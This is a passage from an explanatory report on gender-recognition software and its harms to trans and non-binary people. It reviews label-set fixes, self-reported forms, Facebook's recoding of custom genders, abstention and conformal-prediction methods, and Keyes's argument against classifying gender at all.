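Dong and Wang cite 2021 research by Chong and colleagues, which describes how some trans people deliberately use gender classifiers to check whether they pass, meaning whether others would take them for the gender they are. Dong and Wang think this makes people fit themselves to a machine's standard when they ought to be able to change it.

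They base this on the philosopher Judith Butler, who describes gender as a feedback loop. People dress and behave in response to what others expect, but what they do also gradually changes those expectations. A woman in trousers once looked out of place to most people, but that changed as more women wore them. A classifier does not change in this way unless its developer retrains it. Until then, it applies whatever its training labels implied about men and women, no matter how many people have since started to look different.

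This harm has the least evidence of those described here. The cases show that the practice exists, but not how common it is or whether it leaves people worse off. Dong and Wang themselves list help with passing, and the reassurance a correct label can give, among the possible benefits of gender prediction. A trans woman who tests a photograph at home may simply want an opinion that isn't softened by politeness. Her situation is different if she has to clear the software's check to open an account or board a plane.

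Pacific Standard's *The TSA's Technology Is Discriminating Against Trans People* reports that trans travellers at airports had to reveal or remove binders, which flatten the chest, and packers, which give the shape of a penis under clothing. People wear these so that others will see their gender correctly. A traveller who leaves them at home to avoid an alarm gives that up for the day.

Adaptation also works only for people whose label is on the list. A trans man can try to get his label changed from "female" to "male", and may succeed with one company's software and fail with another's. A non-binary person who gets the label changed is still misclassified, because neither label is correct.

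### Why the same people are harmed repeatedly

If a scanner gave false alarms at random to 5% of travellers, almost everyone would set it off occasionally. The chance of the same person setting it off on five flights in a row would be 0.05 to the fifth power, or about one in three million. Costanza-Chock, by contrast, stood in the Detroit line already knowing what would happen. The cause was a mismatch between Costanza-Chock's body and the scanner's available norms, so the problem would recur at every airport that used those norms.

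More than 1,000 TSA scanners were due for the new software, according to Baker (2023) in *Leidos to upgrade TSA's security screening software*. If a thousand officers judged travellers individually, each would make different mistakes, and a traveller stopped by one might have better luck with the next. But when all the machines share a label set, a person whom it leaves out faces the same problem at every machine. A non-binary person could not avoid the problem by switching from Amazon to Microsoft either, because every gender classifier in the 2019 audit had exactly two labels.

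Classifiers can also repeatedly mislabel the same people, as they did with darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. But those errors could be reduced without changing the list of categories. Scheuerman and colleagues report that all three companies in that audit later released updated software that was more accurate for these women. Retraining could not reduce the errors for non-binary people in the same way, because the list had no label for them.

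The difference matters to someone who wants to appeal. If an officer presses the wrong button, the traveller can say so, and the officer can press the other one and repeat the scan. A repeat scan would not have helped Costanza-Chock, because it would only have moved the yellow patch from the groin to the chest. Nobody at the checkpoint could add another option. That took a decision by TSA and new software from the manufacturer, and the change came about fifteen months after TSA announced it. Once the software was ready, though, a single upgrade could fix the problem at every checkpoint, which would be much easier than changing the habits of a thousand officers.

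## The case for better categories

The mathematics of classification does not require exactly two genders. The people who built the face databases chose "male" and "female", mostly without recording why, and other builders could choose differently. In the 2019 audit of commercial services, the average service mislabelled about 1,210 of the 2,450 Instagram pictures. In 1,050 of these, neither label fitted the person, so better training on the same two labels could have removed only the other 160 or so errors. Missing labels cause a smaller share of the errors among the general public, but they cause every error for a non-binary person.

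Quaresmini and Zanotti start from the fact that companies already sell and use gender recognition commercially, regardless of ethical objections. They accept that a complete ban would presumably protect the people the software misgenders, but they doubt that a ban is feasible and look for a more practical option. They offer no evidence about how hard a ban would be. Google stopped labelling gender in 2020 and TSA dropped its two buttons, so organisations can remove the category when they want to. But Ferreira and Valença found Amazon and Face++ still offering gender labels in July 2026, and a customer who wants these labels can switch supplier. People the software will soon classify have more to gain from better categories than from a ban that may never happen.

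### More labels, and more than one at a time

The obvious fix for a missing label is to add it, and most of the evidence that this works comes from forms that people fill in themselves. In the survey experiment *Examining the Impact of Question Construction on Reporting of Sexual Identity*, young adults saw either a short list of sexual identities or a longer one. Of the 642 who saw the longer list, 77 (12%) chose an answer that wasn't on the short list. Only 2.1% of women chose "gay or lesbian" on the longer list, compared with 6.6% on the short one, presumably because some preferred "queer" or "pansexual". A missing label therefore also inflates the counts for similar labels.

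*Revealing the queer-spectrum in STEM through robust demographic data collection* found something similar for gender among engineering and computing students at four American universities. On a conventional question, 0.15% of 2,542 students gave a gender other than male or female. On a later version with seven named options and a space to write in another, 1.13% of 1,932 students did. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the longer list, because some students in the first group could choose only "male" or "female". The two versions also ran in different semesters, so this was not a controlled experiment, but a change of students is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

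A longer list doesn't help someone who fits two of its labels but can choose only one. A trans man who has to choose between "male" and "transgender" leaves out something true whichever he picks. Letting people tick several boxes avoids this, and a classifier can assign several labels if its developer gives each one a separate yes-or-no output. Of the students who reported a gender other than male or female on the longer list, 78% chose more than one label, although that was only around 20 people.

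Adding a label to a face classifier is harder than adding one to a form because the classifier needs pictures of people who use the label. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that the few datasets that include non-binary people are not public, for privacy reasons. They consider using computer-generated faces but worry that these would repeat stereotypes, since image generators have tended to give non-binary people purple hair. Even with good pictures, the classifier would learn only what people who call themselves non-binary tend to look like. A model given a "nonbinary" label will also not necessarily use it sensibly.

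### Labels that change over time

A correct label can become wrong over time. Quaresmini and Primiero (2023), in *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, argue that this problem needs a different solution from a missing label. If the only options for a non-binary person are "male" and "female", the label set is incomplete, and the solution is to extend it. If a person's correct label changes from "male" to "female", the old record becomes what this report calls a wrong label, and adding more labels won't help because the set already contains both.

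They use trans people as their example, arguing that a trans person's identity shifts over time. That describes genderfluid people, whose gender changes, better than it describes many trans women, who would say they were always women and the record was wrong from the start. Both groups need someone to be able to change their records.

Quaresmini and Primiero propose attaching a time to each label and measuring how quickly labels go out of date. In their example, one of the five men in a dataset is at first labeled "female", an error rate of 0.2. Later, three of the five are, a rate of 0.6. The change rate is the difference, 0.4. They call a system reliable over a period if its change rate stays below a limit that the operator considers safe. They call a label set complete if it contains a correct label for everyone throughout the period. By their definition, a system can be fair only if it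 is reliable and its label set is complete.

They have not yet built this theory into a working tool. It can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose a company stores gender labels for 1,000 customers, and 20 of them change gender over five years. The error rate rises by 0.02. If the safe limit is 0.1, the system still counts as reliable, although it is wrong about all 20. The company could calculate a separate rate for trans customers, but only if it knew who they were. Quaresmini and Primiero acknowledge that their method relies on a user to supply the right label for each person. If a company can get up-to-date labels from its customers, it might as well store those.

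### Free text

An empty text box lets people write whatever label fits, so none is missing. It also lets people who reject the category say so, which no list of genders does. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms*, showed five versions of a gender question to 350 people, 212 of them non-binary. Participants imagined filling it in for a doctor, a social media site or a dating app. The text box was the most popular version among non-binary participants in all three settings, with 49% to 61% calling it the best. Men and women also liked it best for the doctor and for social media, but preferred tick-boxes for dating. One participant pointed out that a dating app might be unable to match people who described themselves in their own words.

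Free text does less well when the people answering care less about the question. At one of the four universities, researchers replaced the longer list with an empty box, and the share of students who left the question blank rose from 0.2% to 5.57%. Those students had answered the question just before it, about race, so they had not given up on the survey. A few others wrote "heterosexual", which is a sexual orientation. *How to Do Better with Gender on Surveys* (Spiel, Haimson and Lottridge, 2019) describes an earlier trial of an empty box on two groups. Users of the blogging site Tumblr were delighted, but hundreds of fantasy football players responded aggressively, some with personal attacks on the researchers.

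Someone also has to sort the answers. *Transgender-inclusive measures of sex/gender for population surveys* warns that this takes a long time, that the result may not be what the respondent wanted, and that some answers, such as "human", can't be sorted. It recommends asking people which listed category fits best and giving them a separate box for their own words, so that they do the sorting themselves. Grijseels, Banqueri and colleagues (2025), in *Ten simple rules for queer data collection and analysis by STEM researchers*, recommend a fairly long list that allows several answers, with a box for self-description and an option not to answer. That seems the best compromise for most forms.

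### Asking instead of predicting

All the evidence on forms comes from asking people their gender, which is itself a repair. It fixes most wrong labels, because people rarely mistake their own gender. Whether it also fixes missing labels and inapplicable categories depends on the question. The table shows the share of non-binary participants in the study by Scheuerman and colleagues who said they would refuse to fill in each version of the form, even if required.

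| Version of the question | Doctor | Social media | Dating app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 21% | 51% | 78% |
| Male, female or other | 0% | 15% | 45% |
| Male, female or "something else", with a text box | 3% | 18% | 28% |
| Text box only | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| Tick-boxes, several allowed | 2% | 10% | 10% |

Most people will answer a bad question to see a doctor, but many would give up a dating app rather than answer one. Some said they would lie, and one described this as being made to misgender themselves. Offering "Other" as an option reduced refusals considerably, though many participants disliked the word, and one wrote that it creates an "island of misfit toys". Each group had only 63 to 82 people, many probably recruited through online trans communities, and people who say they would refuse a hypothetical form might fill in a real one. Differences of a few percentage points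 between versions mean little, but the gap between 78% and 10% is too large to dismiss.

Participants also criticised the wording of the tick-boxes. Listing "transgender (female-to-male)" separately from "male" implied to some that trans men are not men. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest using "man / male (cis or trans)" instead, and asking separately whether someone is trans only where it matters.

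It is often better to ask for the specific information needed than to ask about gender. Grijseels and colleagues give the example of a study of uterine health, which should ask whether participants have a uterus, since neither sex nor gender settles this. A social media site that needs to write "commented on her post" can ask for a pronoun. This is the only fix that properly helps people to whom gender categories don't apply, because it gives them a question they can answer.

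### Predict, then ask for a correction

The correction procedure that Quaresmini and Zanotti propose, mentioned earlier, combines prediction with asking. It has four steps.

1. The program analyses a picture of the user's face and predicts a gender. It uses an existing image-recognition network, further trained on faces labelled "male" and "female", which Quaresmini and Zanotti convert to "man" and "woman".
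2. It displays the prediction and asks the user to type the correct label if this one is wrong, or to leave the box blank if it is right.
3. It waits five seconds.
4. If the user has typed "man", "woman" or "non-binary", the program returns that answer. Otherwise it returns its own prediction.

The procedure is modeled on how people correct each other in conversation. It can fix any wrong label, and it can fix a missing one as long as the designers have put the person's term on the list of valid answers.

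The program treats silence as agreement, so someone who reads slowly, looks away or is too taken aback to type ends up with the predicted label. Someone who types "genderqueer" does too, and so would someone who types "nonbinary" without the hyphen if a programmer followed the published steps literally. Quaresmini and Zanotti let the program keep a user's picture and correction for training only if the user actively agrees. They don't think consent should be the default there, and it isn't clear why it should be the default for the label.

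Because the training pictures carry only two labels, the program at first never predicts "non-binary", so every non-binary user sees a wrong label and has to correct it. Only about one in eight non-binary people in the Canadian survey corrected others most or all of the time. Typing a word is probably easier than confronting a person, but many may still let the five seconds pass without correcting the label. Quaresmini and Zanotti recognise that placing this burden on people who already face discrimination may be unjust, and leave the question for later work.

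They expect the program to improve as users donate corrections, and suggest checking its accuracy at regular intervals, perhaps once a year. Meanwhile, the label set goes out of date as people adopt new terms. From this they derive a claim about usefulness, which they write as

U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

where A is the system's accuracy at time t and L is the incompleteness of its label set. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.88 while incompleteness rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The ratio falls from 8 to about 7.3, so the system has become less useful although it makes fewer mistakes.

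Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They call for studies that measure all three quantities over several years, but they don't explain how to quantify incompleteness. Under their formula, a system with a complete label set would have an L of zero and therefore infinite usefulness, even if it guessed at random. The idea that accuracy matters less as the label set gets worse is sensible, but nothing supports the precision that the division adds.

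### Why predict at all?

Quaresmini and Zanotti raise the objection that the program could skip the prediction if people will be asked anyway, and they largely concede it. Their procedure is slower and less automatic than ordinary gender recognition, which they accept for the sake of fairness. They add that the corrections could help build more inclusive datasets.

This answers someone who wants fully automatic software, but not someone who would rather just ask users their gender. Asking is at least as fair, costs less to build and doesn't begin by misgendering some users. An app could also collect donated photographs and labels without guessing first. Quaresmini and Zanotti agree that when we don't know someone's gender, it is best to ask. The prediction saves most users from typing a word, which is a small benefit. It would matter more where people can't be asked, as with a security camera,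 but they couldn't correct the label in that case. Quaresmini and Zanotti expect the procedure to be realistic only in apps on phones and similar devices.

Twitter used a looser version of the same idea. According to Inverse's *Twitter guesses your gender to serve you ads*, the site guessed users' genders, and those who found the right page in their settings could change the guess to male, female or a term of their own. *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021), a pilot study of 109 users, found that Twitter had misgendered 19% of them. Inverse treated the existence of the guess as news, so many users had probably never seen it, and the option to correct it would have done little for them.

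The other objection is that people might lie. If an underground car park reserved the spaces nearest the entrance for women, a man could "correct" his label and take one. Quaresmini and Zanotti reply that gender recognition should never decide who gets a service or an advantage. People would then have little reason to lie. They would rule out the car park, the women-only app Giggle, and a ticket machine that gives women a discount on 8 March. They would allow an online clothes shop to use a predicted gender to choose which section a customer sees first, as long as the customer can correct the prediction beforehand.

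The reply is consistent but concedes a lot. Someone would have to forbid the uses in which a wrong label does the most damage, and Quaresmini and Zanotti turned to repair partly because they doubted that a ban was feasible. A narrower ban may be easier to pass than a complete one, but they don't argue for this. The remaining uses are mostly low-stakes ones such as the clothes shop, which could put two links on its front page instead of using a classifier.

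### Many options on the screen, two in the database

A company can also improve its categories only where users see them. *Programming Violence Under a Progressive Surface* (Bivens, 2016) describes how Facebook did this. In February 2014 the site added a "custom" gender with 56 new options, including "agender" and "non-binary", and received considerable praise. A year later it let some users type their own term.

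Anyone who chose a custom gender also had to choose "he", "she" or "they" as a pronoun. Bivens used a Facebook tool for programmers to look up the gender the database returned for these users, and found that it depended only on the pronoun. The database returned female for a user who chose "gender questioning" and "she", and no gender for users who chose "they". The sign-up page still required new members to pick male or female, so a non-binary person had to give a false answer before reaching the 56 options.

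Facebook must have stored the chosen terms, since it displayed them on people's profiles. But a program that requested a user's gender received the recoded value. For users recoded as male or female, the new options had supplied a missing label, but the recoding changed it back to a wrong one. The blank result for "they" might suit someone who wants no gender on record, but it leaves a non-binary person out of any count by gender.

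Bivens thinks Facebook did this because advertisers wanted data in two categories. That is plausible, though the lookups could show only what the software did, not why. She also reports the criticism that the new options let a company record people's genders more exactly and so monitor a vulnerable group more closely. Recoding doesn't remove this risk if the exact term is still stored.

Researchers do the same thing when a group is too small to analyse. Grijseels and colleagues warn against putting everyone who isn't male into the female group or merging all the smaller groups into one. They would rather a study report that it had too few non-binary participants to draw conclusions about them.

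Scheuerman and colleagues suggest storing gender in databases as text instead of as a choice between two values, so that a form can change without breaking the software behind it. This is easiest for an app with no users yet. If an older site replaces two buttons with a text box, its database still holds the answers of everyone who joined before. Those records don't show which of the people stored as "female" would have written something else, so the site's operators would have to ask them again.

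## The case for letting the system decline to answer

A company that adds labels, accepts free text and updates old records may still have no label for the next person. Bowker and Star doubted that any classification system could cover everything. Gender terms support their view, since Facebook added a text box even after introducing 56 new options. If no list is ever complete, a program that always answers will sometimes mislabel people whom nobody thought to include, so it should be able to output "don't know".

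In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) argue that classifiers in general should be able to decline to answer. They call this ability "a basic safeguard" because no classifier can be reliable on every input.

Abstention has an advantage over a longer list of labels, because the designers don't need to know which labels are missing. Someone who rejects gender categories altogether may also mind "don't know" less than "other", because "other" still puts them in a category, while "don't know" describes only the program's evidence. Abstention is also easy to add, since gender classifiers already compute a score for each label, and a customer who receives the scores can ignore any answer with a low one. For example, a customer would have lost almost nothing by ignoring Clarifai's answer for the woman next to the statue, which had a score of 0.500002.

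A program that declines to answer needs a fallback. An online clothes shop can show every section, and an app can ask the user. The old airport scanners needed a male or female setting before each scan, so declining would have required another way to check the traveller.

### Chow's rule

In the 1950s, engineers were building machines to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on bank cheques. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters hard to tell apart, and a misread digit could go unnoticed. C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation's research centre, published a solution in 1957, reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow let the machine choose "reject" instead of naming a character. The designer sets a penalty for each outcome in advance, and different mistakes can have different penalties. Chow noted that reading a four as an asterisk may be less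 serious than reading it as a nine.

In the simplest version, a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and declining costs d. Suppose the program's top label has probability p of being right. If the program answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Declining costs d whatever the truth is. Declining is therefore cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, which is the same as

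p < 1 − d

If d is 0.2, the program should decline whenever its top probability is below 0.8. At 0.73, answering has an expected loss of 0.27, which is more than 0.2, so the program withholds the label. At 0.95, the expected loss is 0.05, so it answers. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a program can follow the rule without estimating every probability exactly.

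The penalties can take values other than 0 and 1. A second paper by Chow, from 1970, gives the general formula, in which d is the extra penalty for declining divided by the extra penalty for an error, both compared with a correct answer. If a shop thinks misgendering a customer is ten times as bad as having to ask, d is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.9. With two labels, the top probability can't be below 0.5, so a program with d above 0.5 never declines.

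Chow proved that no other rule has a lower error rate while declining the same share of cases. But declining also discards correct answers. If a program declines to label 100 faces that each have a top probability of 73%, it avoids about 27 errors and gives up about 73 correct labels.

The proof assumes the probabilities are accurate. A program that reports 95% for faces it labels correctly only 80% of the time will answer too often. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each label. Separate thresholds could suit gender classifiers, because most of the errors in *Gender Shades* were women labelled as men. A stricter threshold for "male" might have caught more of these errors than a single threshold for both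 labels.

### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule requires someone to choose a value for d. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, object that this is often hard to do sensibly. They give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where it is not obvious how bad the handover is compared with a driving error. Their method instead lets the user choose an acceptable error rate.

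Researchers call this approach selective classification and measure it with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases that the program answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a program receives 1,000 cases, answers 900 and gets 18 of them wrong. Its coverage is 900/1,000, or 90%, and its selective risk is 18/900, or 2%.

To judge whether the program declined on the right cases, a tester also needs to know what it would have answered. If 30 of the 100 withheld labels were wrong, answering everything would have produced 48 errors in 1,000 cases, a rate of 4.8%. Declining then reduced the error rate to 2%, but it also withheld 70 correct answers. If only two of the withheld labels were wrong, the error rate would have been 2% even if the program had answered everything, so declining did not lower it.

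It is easy to improve either coverage or selective risk, the error rate on the cases a program answers, by letting the other get worse. A program that answers only one very easy case in a thousand will probably have a selective risk of zero. Researchers therefore vary the threshold and plot selective risk against coverage, which gives a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies this method to cervical screening, with the aim of referring uncertain cases to a person. But the curve is an average over everyone tested, and a program may decline far more often for some groups than for others.

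### How a network learns to abstain

The simplest method is to set a threshold on the top softmax percentage of a network that somebody has already trained. In their 2017 paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a way to choose the threshold so that the error rate will very probably stay below a target:

1. Take a sample of labelled cases that the network did not train on, and sort them by top percentage.
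2. Try a threshold and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. From that count, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for bad luck in the sample.
4. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold so that the program answers more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

With 5,000 cases, this takes 13 rounds. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a network that labelled about 93.5% of the pictures correctly. They set a target error rate of 1% and allowed a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. The program answered 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

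A network trained to answer everything may devote part of its training to cases it will later decline. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), they trained two outputs of one network together, one to give the label and the other to decide whether to answer. The training penalises the network if it answers less than a chosen share of cases. The table compares this network's error rates on CIFAR-10 with those of an ordinary network with a simple threshold.

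| Coverage | Softmax threshold | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

Both methods cut the error rate by more than half when they decline to classify a tenth of the pictures. SelectiveNet's further advantage is small and may have little to do with learning when to abstain. *COVER* (2026), which applies abstention to sleep-stage classification, cites 2023 research by Feng and colleagues that traced the gains mainly to a better-trained classifier. Other developers combine several networks trained from different starting points, one of the methods that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reviews. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) extends abstention to the reasoning of language models.

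Good results on pictures of objects don't carry over directly to gender. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline: ambiguity rejection, when the program can't reliably choose between its categories, and novelty rejection, when the input is too different from the training data. Most of the methods described here deal with ambiguity.

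More training data does not always remove ambiguity. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that two categories can overlap because the data lack the information that would separate them. A photograph, for example, doesn't record how people describe their own gender. If a man and a woman have very similar faces, the program couldn't distinguish them even after training on a million more photographs, so it would still have to decline to classify such faces.

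O'Neill and Costello describe a related case in which 100 people are identical in every recorded detail, and exactly 50 of them have the characteristic that a program is trying to predict. The program has plenty of evidence, but either answer would be wrong for half the group. They argue that a program should abstain here too, and that ordinary classifiers answer anyway.

### Passing the case to a person

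Chow expected rejected patterns to go through the machine again or to a human inspector. His rule does not account for whether the inspector would do better, but a newer approach called learning to defer does. According to *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), the program usually trains on examples that include both the correct label and a human expert's answer. It can then learn which cases the expert handles well, and training weighs errors against the cost of the expert's time.

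*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the best rule for a classifier that is already trained: defer to the expert if the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking. Suppose the classifier has a 27% chance of being wrong about a face, the penalty for an error is 1, and the penalty for asking is 0.05. If the expert has a 10% chance of being wrong, the difference is 0.17 and the classifier should defer. If the expert's chance of being wrong is 25%, the difference is only 0.02, so the classifier should keep the case despite its 27% chance of error.

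If the expert is never wrong, the rule becomes Chow's rule again, with d as the penalty for asking. For gender identity, the nearest thing to such an expert is the person in the picture. Deferring to that person means asking them, which works for everyone only if they can give an answer that isn't on the program's list.

Most systems that decline to answer would pass the decision to a human reviewer who does not know the person being classified. Giggle's human reviewer overruled the software and blocked Roxanne Tickle, and Quaresmini and Zanotti consider this a mistake. A reviewer who works from the same photograph has no more information about the person's identity than the software does.

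The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems but gives little detail on how it should work, as Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*. They propose a classifier that withholds a prediction if it looks discriminatory or is uncertain. To detect discrimination, the system checks whether a person belongs to a subgroup that the classifier seems to treat worse, then compares the prediction with the outcomes of similar people inside and outside the favoured group. A human reviewer receives the case along with the reasons the prediction was withheld. That seems more useful than a bare "don't know", because the reasons help the reviewer look for the relevant information.

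### Returning a set of labels

A program that has narrowed fifty labels down to two can report both, which is better than declining to answer. Conformal prediction produces sets of labels like this. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) describes them as subsets of the possible classes that contain the true class with at least a chosen probability. The usual version of the method needs a sample of cases with known true labels that the classifier was not trained on.

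Suppose a developer has 999 such faces and wants sets that contain the true label at least 99% of the time.

1. For each of the 999 faces, the developer notes what percentage the classifier gave to the true label.
2. The developer sorts these percentages from highest to lowest and takes the 990th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 20%.
3. For a new face, the program returns every label with at least 20%.

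A face with 73% for "male" and 27% for "female" gets both labels. A face with 95% and 5% gets only "male".

The guarantee holds because, if the new face comes from the same source as the other 999, its true label's percentage is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 990 in 1,000 chance of reaching the cutoff. A poor classifier still meets the guarantee, but it returns larger and less useful sets. The 99% is an average over all faces, so it may not hold for a particular person.

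With only two labels, a set that contains both is no more informative than declining. Sets are more useful for longer lists of labels, such as diagnoses, where a doctor can work with three possibilities out of fifty. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two approaches by letting a program decline on some cases and return sets for the rest, while keeping the sets as small as possible.

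### The true label still has to be on the list

All these methods make the closed-set assumption. In Chow's 1957 paper, the probabilities of the known characters add up to 1, which leaves no probability for an unknown one. Geifman and El-Yaniv define the labels as the numbers from 1 to k, and *Selective Conformal Risk Control* does the same. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) adds a rejection symbol to the list, somewhat like a residual category, but the program outputs it when its top probability is too low, not when it has evidence that the input belongs outside the listed classes.

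A threshold therefore detects uncertainty between the known labels. If a non-binary person's face scores about equally for "male" and "female", the program will decline to answer. That is the right result, but it happens because the two scores are close, not because the program has detected that neither label fits. Softmax uses only the gap between scores, so it turns low scores of −5 for "male" and −8 for "female" into 95% and 5%, and a program with a threshold of 80% answers "male". The vision-language models that Miller and colleagues tested often made confident mistakes of this kind. Relying on a threshold to protect non-binary people assumes that they look halfway between men and women, and many don't.

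Selective risk hides the problem just as ordinary accuracy does. In the example with 900 answers and 18 errors, suppose 15 of the other answers concern non-binary people whom the annotators marked as male or female, and the program agreed with the annotators each time. The test counts all 15 as correct, but the program actually made 33 errors, so the true selective risk is 3.7% rather than the measured 2%.

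Chow's 1970 paper shows how to calculate the error rate without checking any answers. If the probabilities are accurate, about 5% of the answers given at 95% probability should be wrong, about 10% of those at 90%, and so on, so the operator can add up the expected errors. This saves a lot of work when reading cheques. In a gender classifier with two labels, however, the remaining 5% is only the probability that the other label is right, so the total leaves out errors on people whom neither label fits.

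Deferring to a person doesn't remove the assumption that one of the listed categories fits if that person has to use the same list. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a program that chooses between its own answer and those of three simulated experts, built from labels that real people gave CIFAR-10 pictures. The program learned to send pictures to the experts best suited to them. But all the experts chose from the same ten categories as the classifier, so none could have reported that a picture belonged to an eleventh.

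The classifier by Lenders and colleagues goes further and switches a prediction to the opposite answer if the prediction looks both unfair and uncertain. That can make sense for a question such as whether someone's income is high or low, because one of the two answers must be right. If applied to gender, it would change a non-binary person's label from one wrong answer to another.

The conformal guarantee fails in the same way. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the chance that a prediction set contains the true label can't exceed the chance that this label is among those already observed. In one of its examples, half of new cases have a previously unseen label, so sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time contain it at most 50% of the time.

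The shortfall is much harder to notice when the group is small. Suppose 20 people in every 1,000 are non-binary and the only labels are "male" and "female". A 99% guarantee must fail, because the sets can contain the true label for at most 980 people. A 90% guarantee might still hold, since the sets could contain the true label for 900 of those 980. An auditor would then find that the system meets its guarantee, although it is wrong about all 20 non-binary people. Even a set containing both labels is wrong for them, because it means that one of the two is correct.

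Xie and colleagues propose fixing this by adding a "joker" to the set when the true label may be one that nobody has recorded yet. The simplest version of their test estimates the chance of a new label from how many labels appear exactly once in the data. If a sample of 10,000 people contains 30 such labels, about 30 in 10,000 new people should have a label not yet seen. This estimate is sensible if annotators can write down any label they find, but it doesn't work for face databases whose annotators had to choose "male" or "female". Both labels occur thousands of times rather than once, so the estimate is zero, however many non-binary people are in the pictures.

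## The case for not classifying people this way at all

In *The Misgendering Machines*, whose survey found that nearly all the research used only two genders, Keyes also argues that designers should avoid gender recognition altogether, even if it became more accurate. Adding labels, asking for corrections and declining uncertain cases would not meet this objection, because they all assume that software may assign people a gender if it does so well.

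### The argument from self-determination

In Keyes's account, a trans woman says that other people were wrong to categorize her as male when she was born. Anyone who agrees with her has to accept that her own knowledge settles her gender, not other people's conclusions. Gender recognition assumes the opposite, because it assigns a gender from outside, whether it goes by bone structure, clothes or hair length, and even if its training pictures include many trans people. Keyes concludes that no system can define people's gender without their consent and still include trans people, and calls the idea of such a system "a contradiction in terms".

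The case for not classifying people by gender at all combines two claims. One is that software can't tell people's gender from their faces, though the 2019 audit showed that it usually can for most people. The other is that gender is for each person to state, so even a correct guess takes something from them, however accurate the software is overall.

Voting illustrates the second claim. A canvasser who correctly guesses from a front yard that the owner votes Democrat takes nothing from anyone. But if an election official filled in the owner's ballot based on the same guess, the official would be taking away the owner's vote, even though the ballot matched what the owner wanted.

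The comparison also suggests a limit that Keyes does not draw. The argument from authority is much stronger when a system records its guess, uses it to open a door, or uses it instead of asking the person, because the guess is then like the official's. A guess that nobody stores or acts on is like the canvasser's.

Some of the uses Keyes found in the research literature are clearly of the second kind. Several papers proposed using gender recognition at the doors of bathrooms and changing rooms to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. The papers don't explain what the operator would do next. Keyes lists the possibilities: check the person's identity documents, send them elsewhere or call the police. Such a system would also give architects a reason to leave out rooms open to all genders, because it would have nothing to check there. Keyes did not observe any of these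 proposals in use.

Another proposal was a billboard that shows car ads to men and dress ads to women. This is closer to the canvasser, since it denies nobody anything. But a trans man who sees the billboard switch to dresses as he approaches learns that the software classified him as a woman, and Keyes counts this as misgendering.

Keyes is also skeptical that better engineering could answer the objection. Keyes argues that errors concentrated on one group are discrimination, even if every algorithm makes errors and trans people are a small part of the population, and adds that trans people already run into similar errors almost everywhere else. Some researchers have added trans people to their training data, but their systems still had to choose from a list, and Keyes doubts that anyone could write one that covered every non-binary gender.

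### What to do instead

Keyes suggests that designers first ask whether a system needs to depend on gender before they build one that does. A building with single, lockable toilets, for example, doesn't need software or a person to check anyone's gender at the door.

Gender may also not be the information the designer wants. An advertiser wants to know what someone is likely to buy, and uses gender as a stand-in. Keyes points out that advertisers had already begun to sort people by their interests and behaviour instead. A list of interests can still carry assumptions about gender, but nobody has to be called a man or a woman.

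Sometimes a system's purpose does depend on gender. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes ticket machines in Berlin that used gender recognition to give women a discount for International Women's Day. The discount was meant for women, so a designer couldn't replace gender with something else. Keyes, the researcher in the title, worried about how such systems would treat trans people and others who don't fit strict ideas of male and female. The machines could have let riders state their gender instead, though some men would then have gotten the discount for a day.

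Keyes recommends that researchers use data in which people state their own gender. In one study in the survey, the researchers already had something close to this for some people. To check a face classifier on Twitter users, they looked for profiles containing words such as "husband" or "mom". The classifier's result matched the profile for 82% of 2,433 users with a female term and 86% of 2,033 users with a male one. For these users, the profile was a better source than the classifier. The researchers presumably wanted the classifier for everyone else, since many profiles contain no such word.

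Keyes would have researchers search profiles for pronouns, hashtags and informal terms such as "enby" (a non-binary person). That is also inference by software, and it will sometimes be wrong. Keyes's objection therefore applies only to inference from the body or face, which ignores what people have written about themselves.

### What thirteen trans people expected

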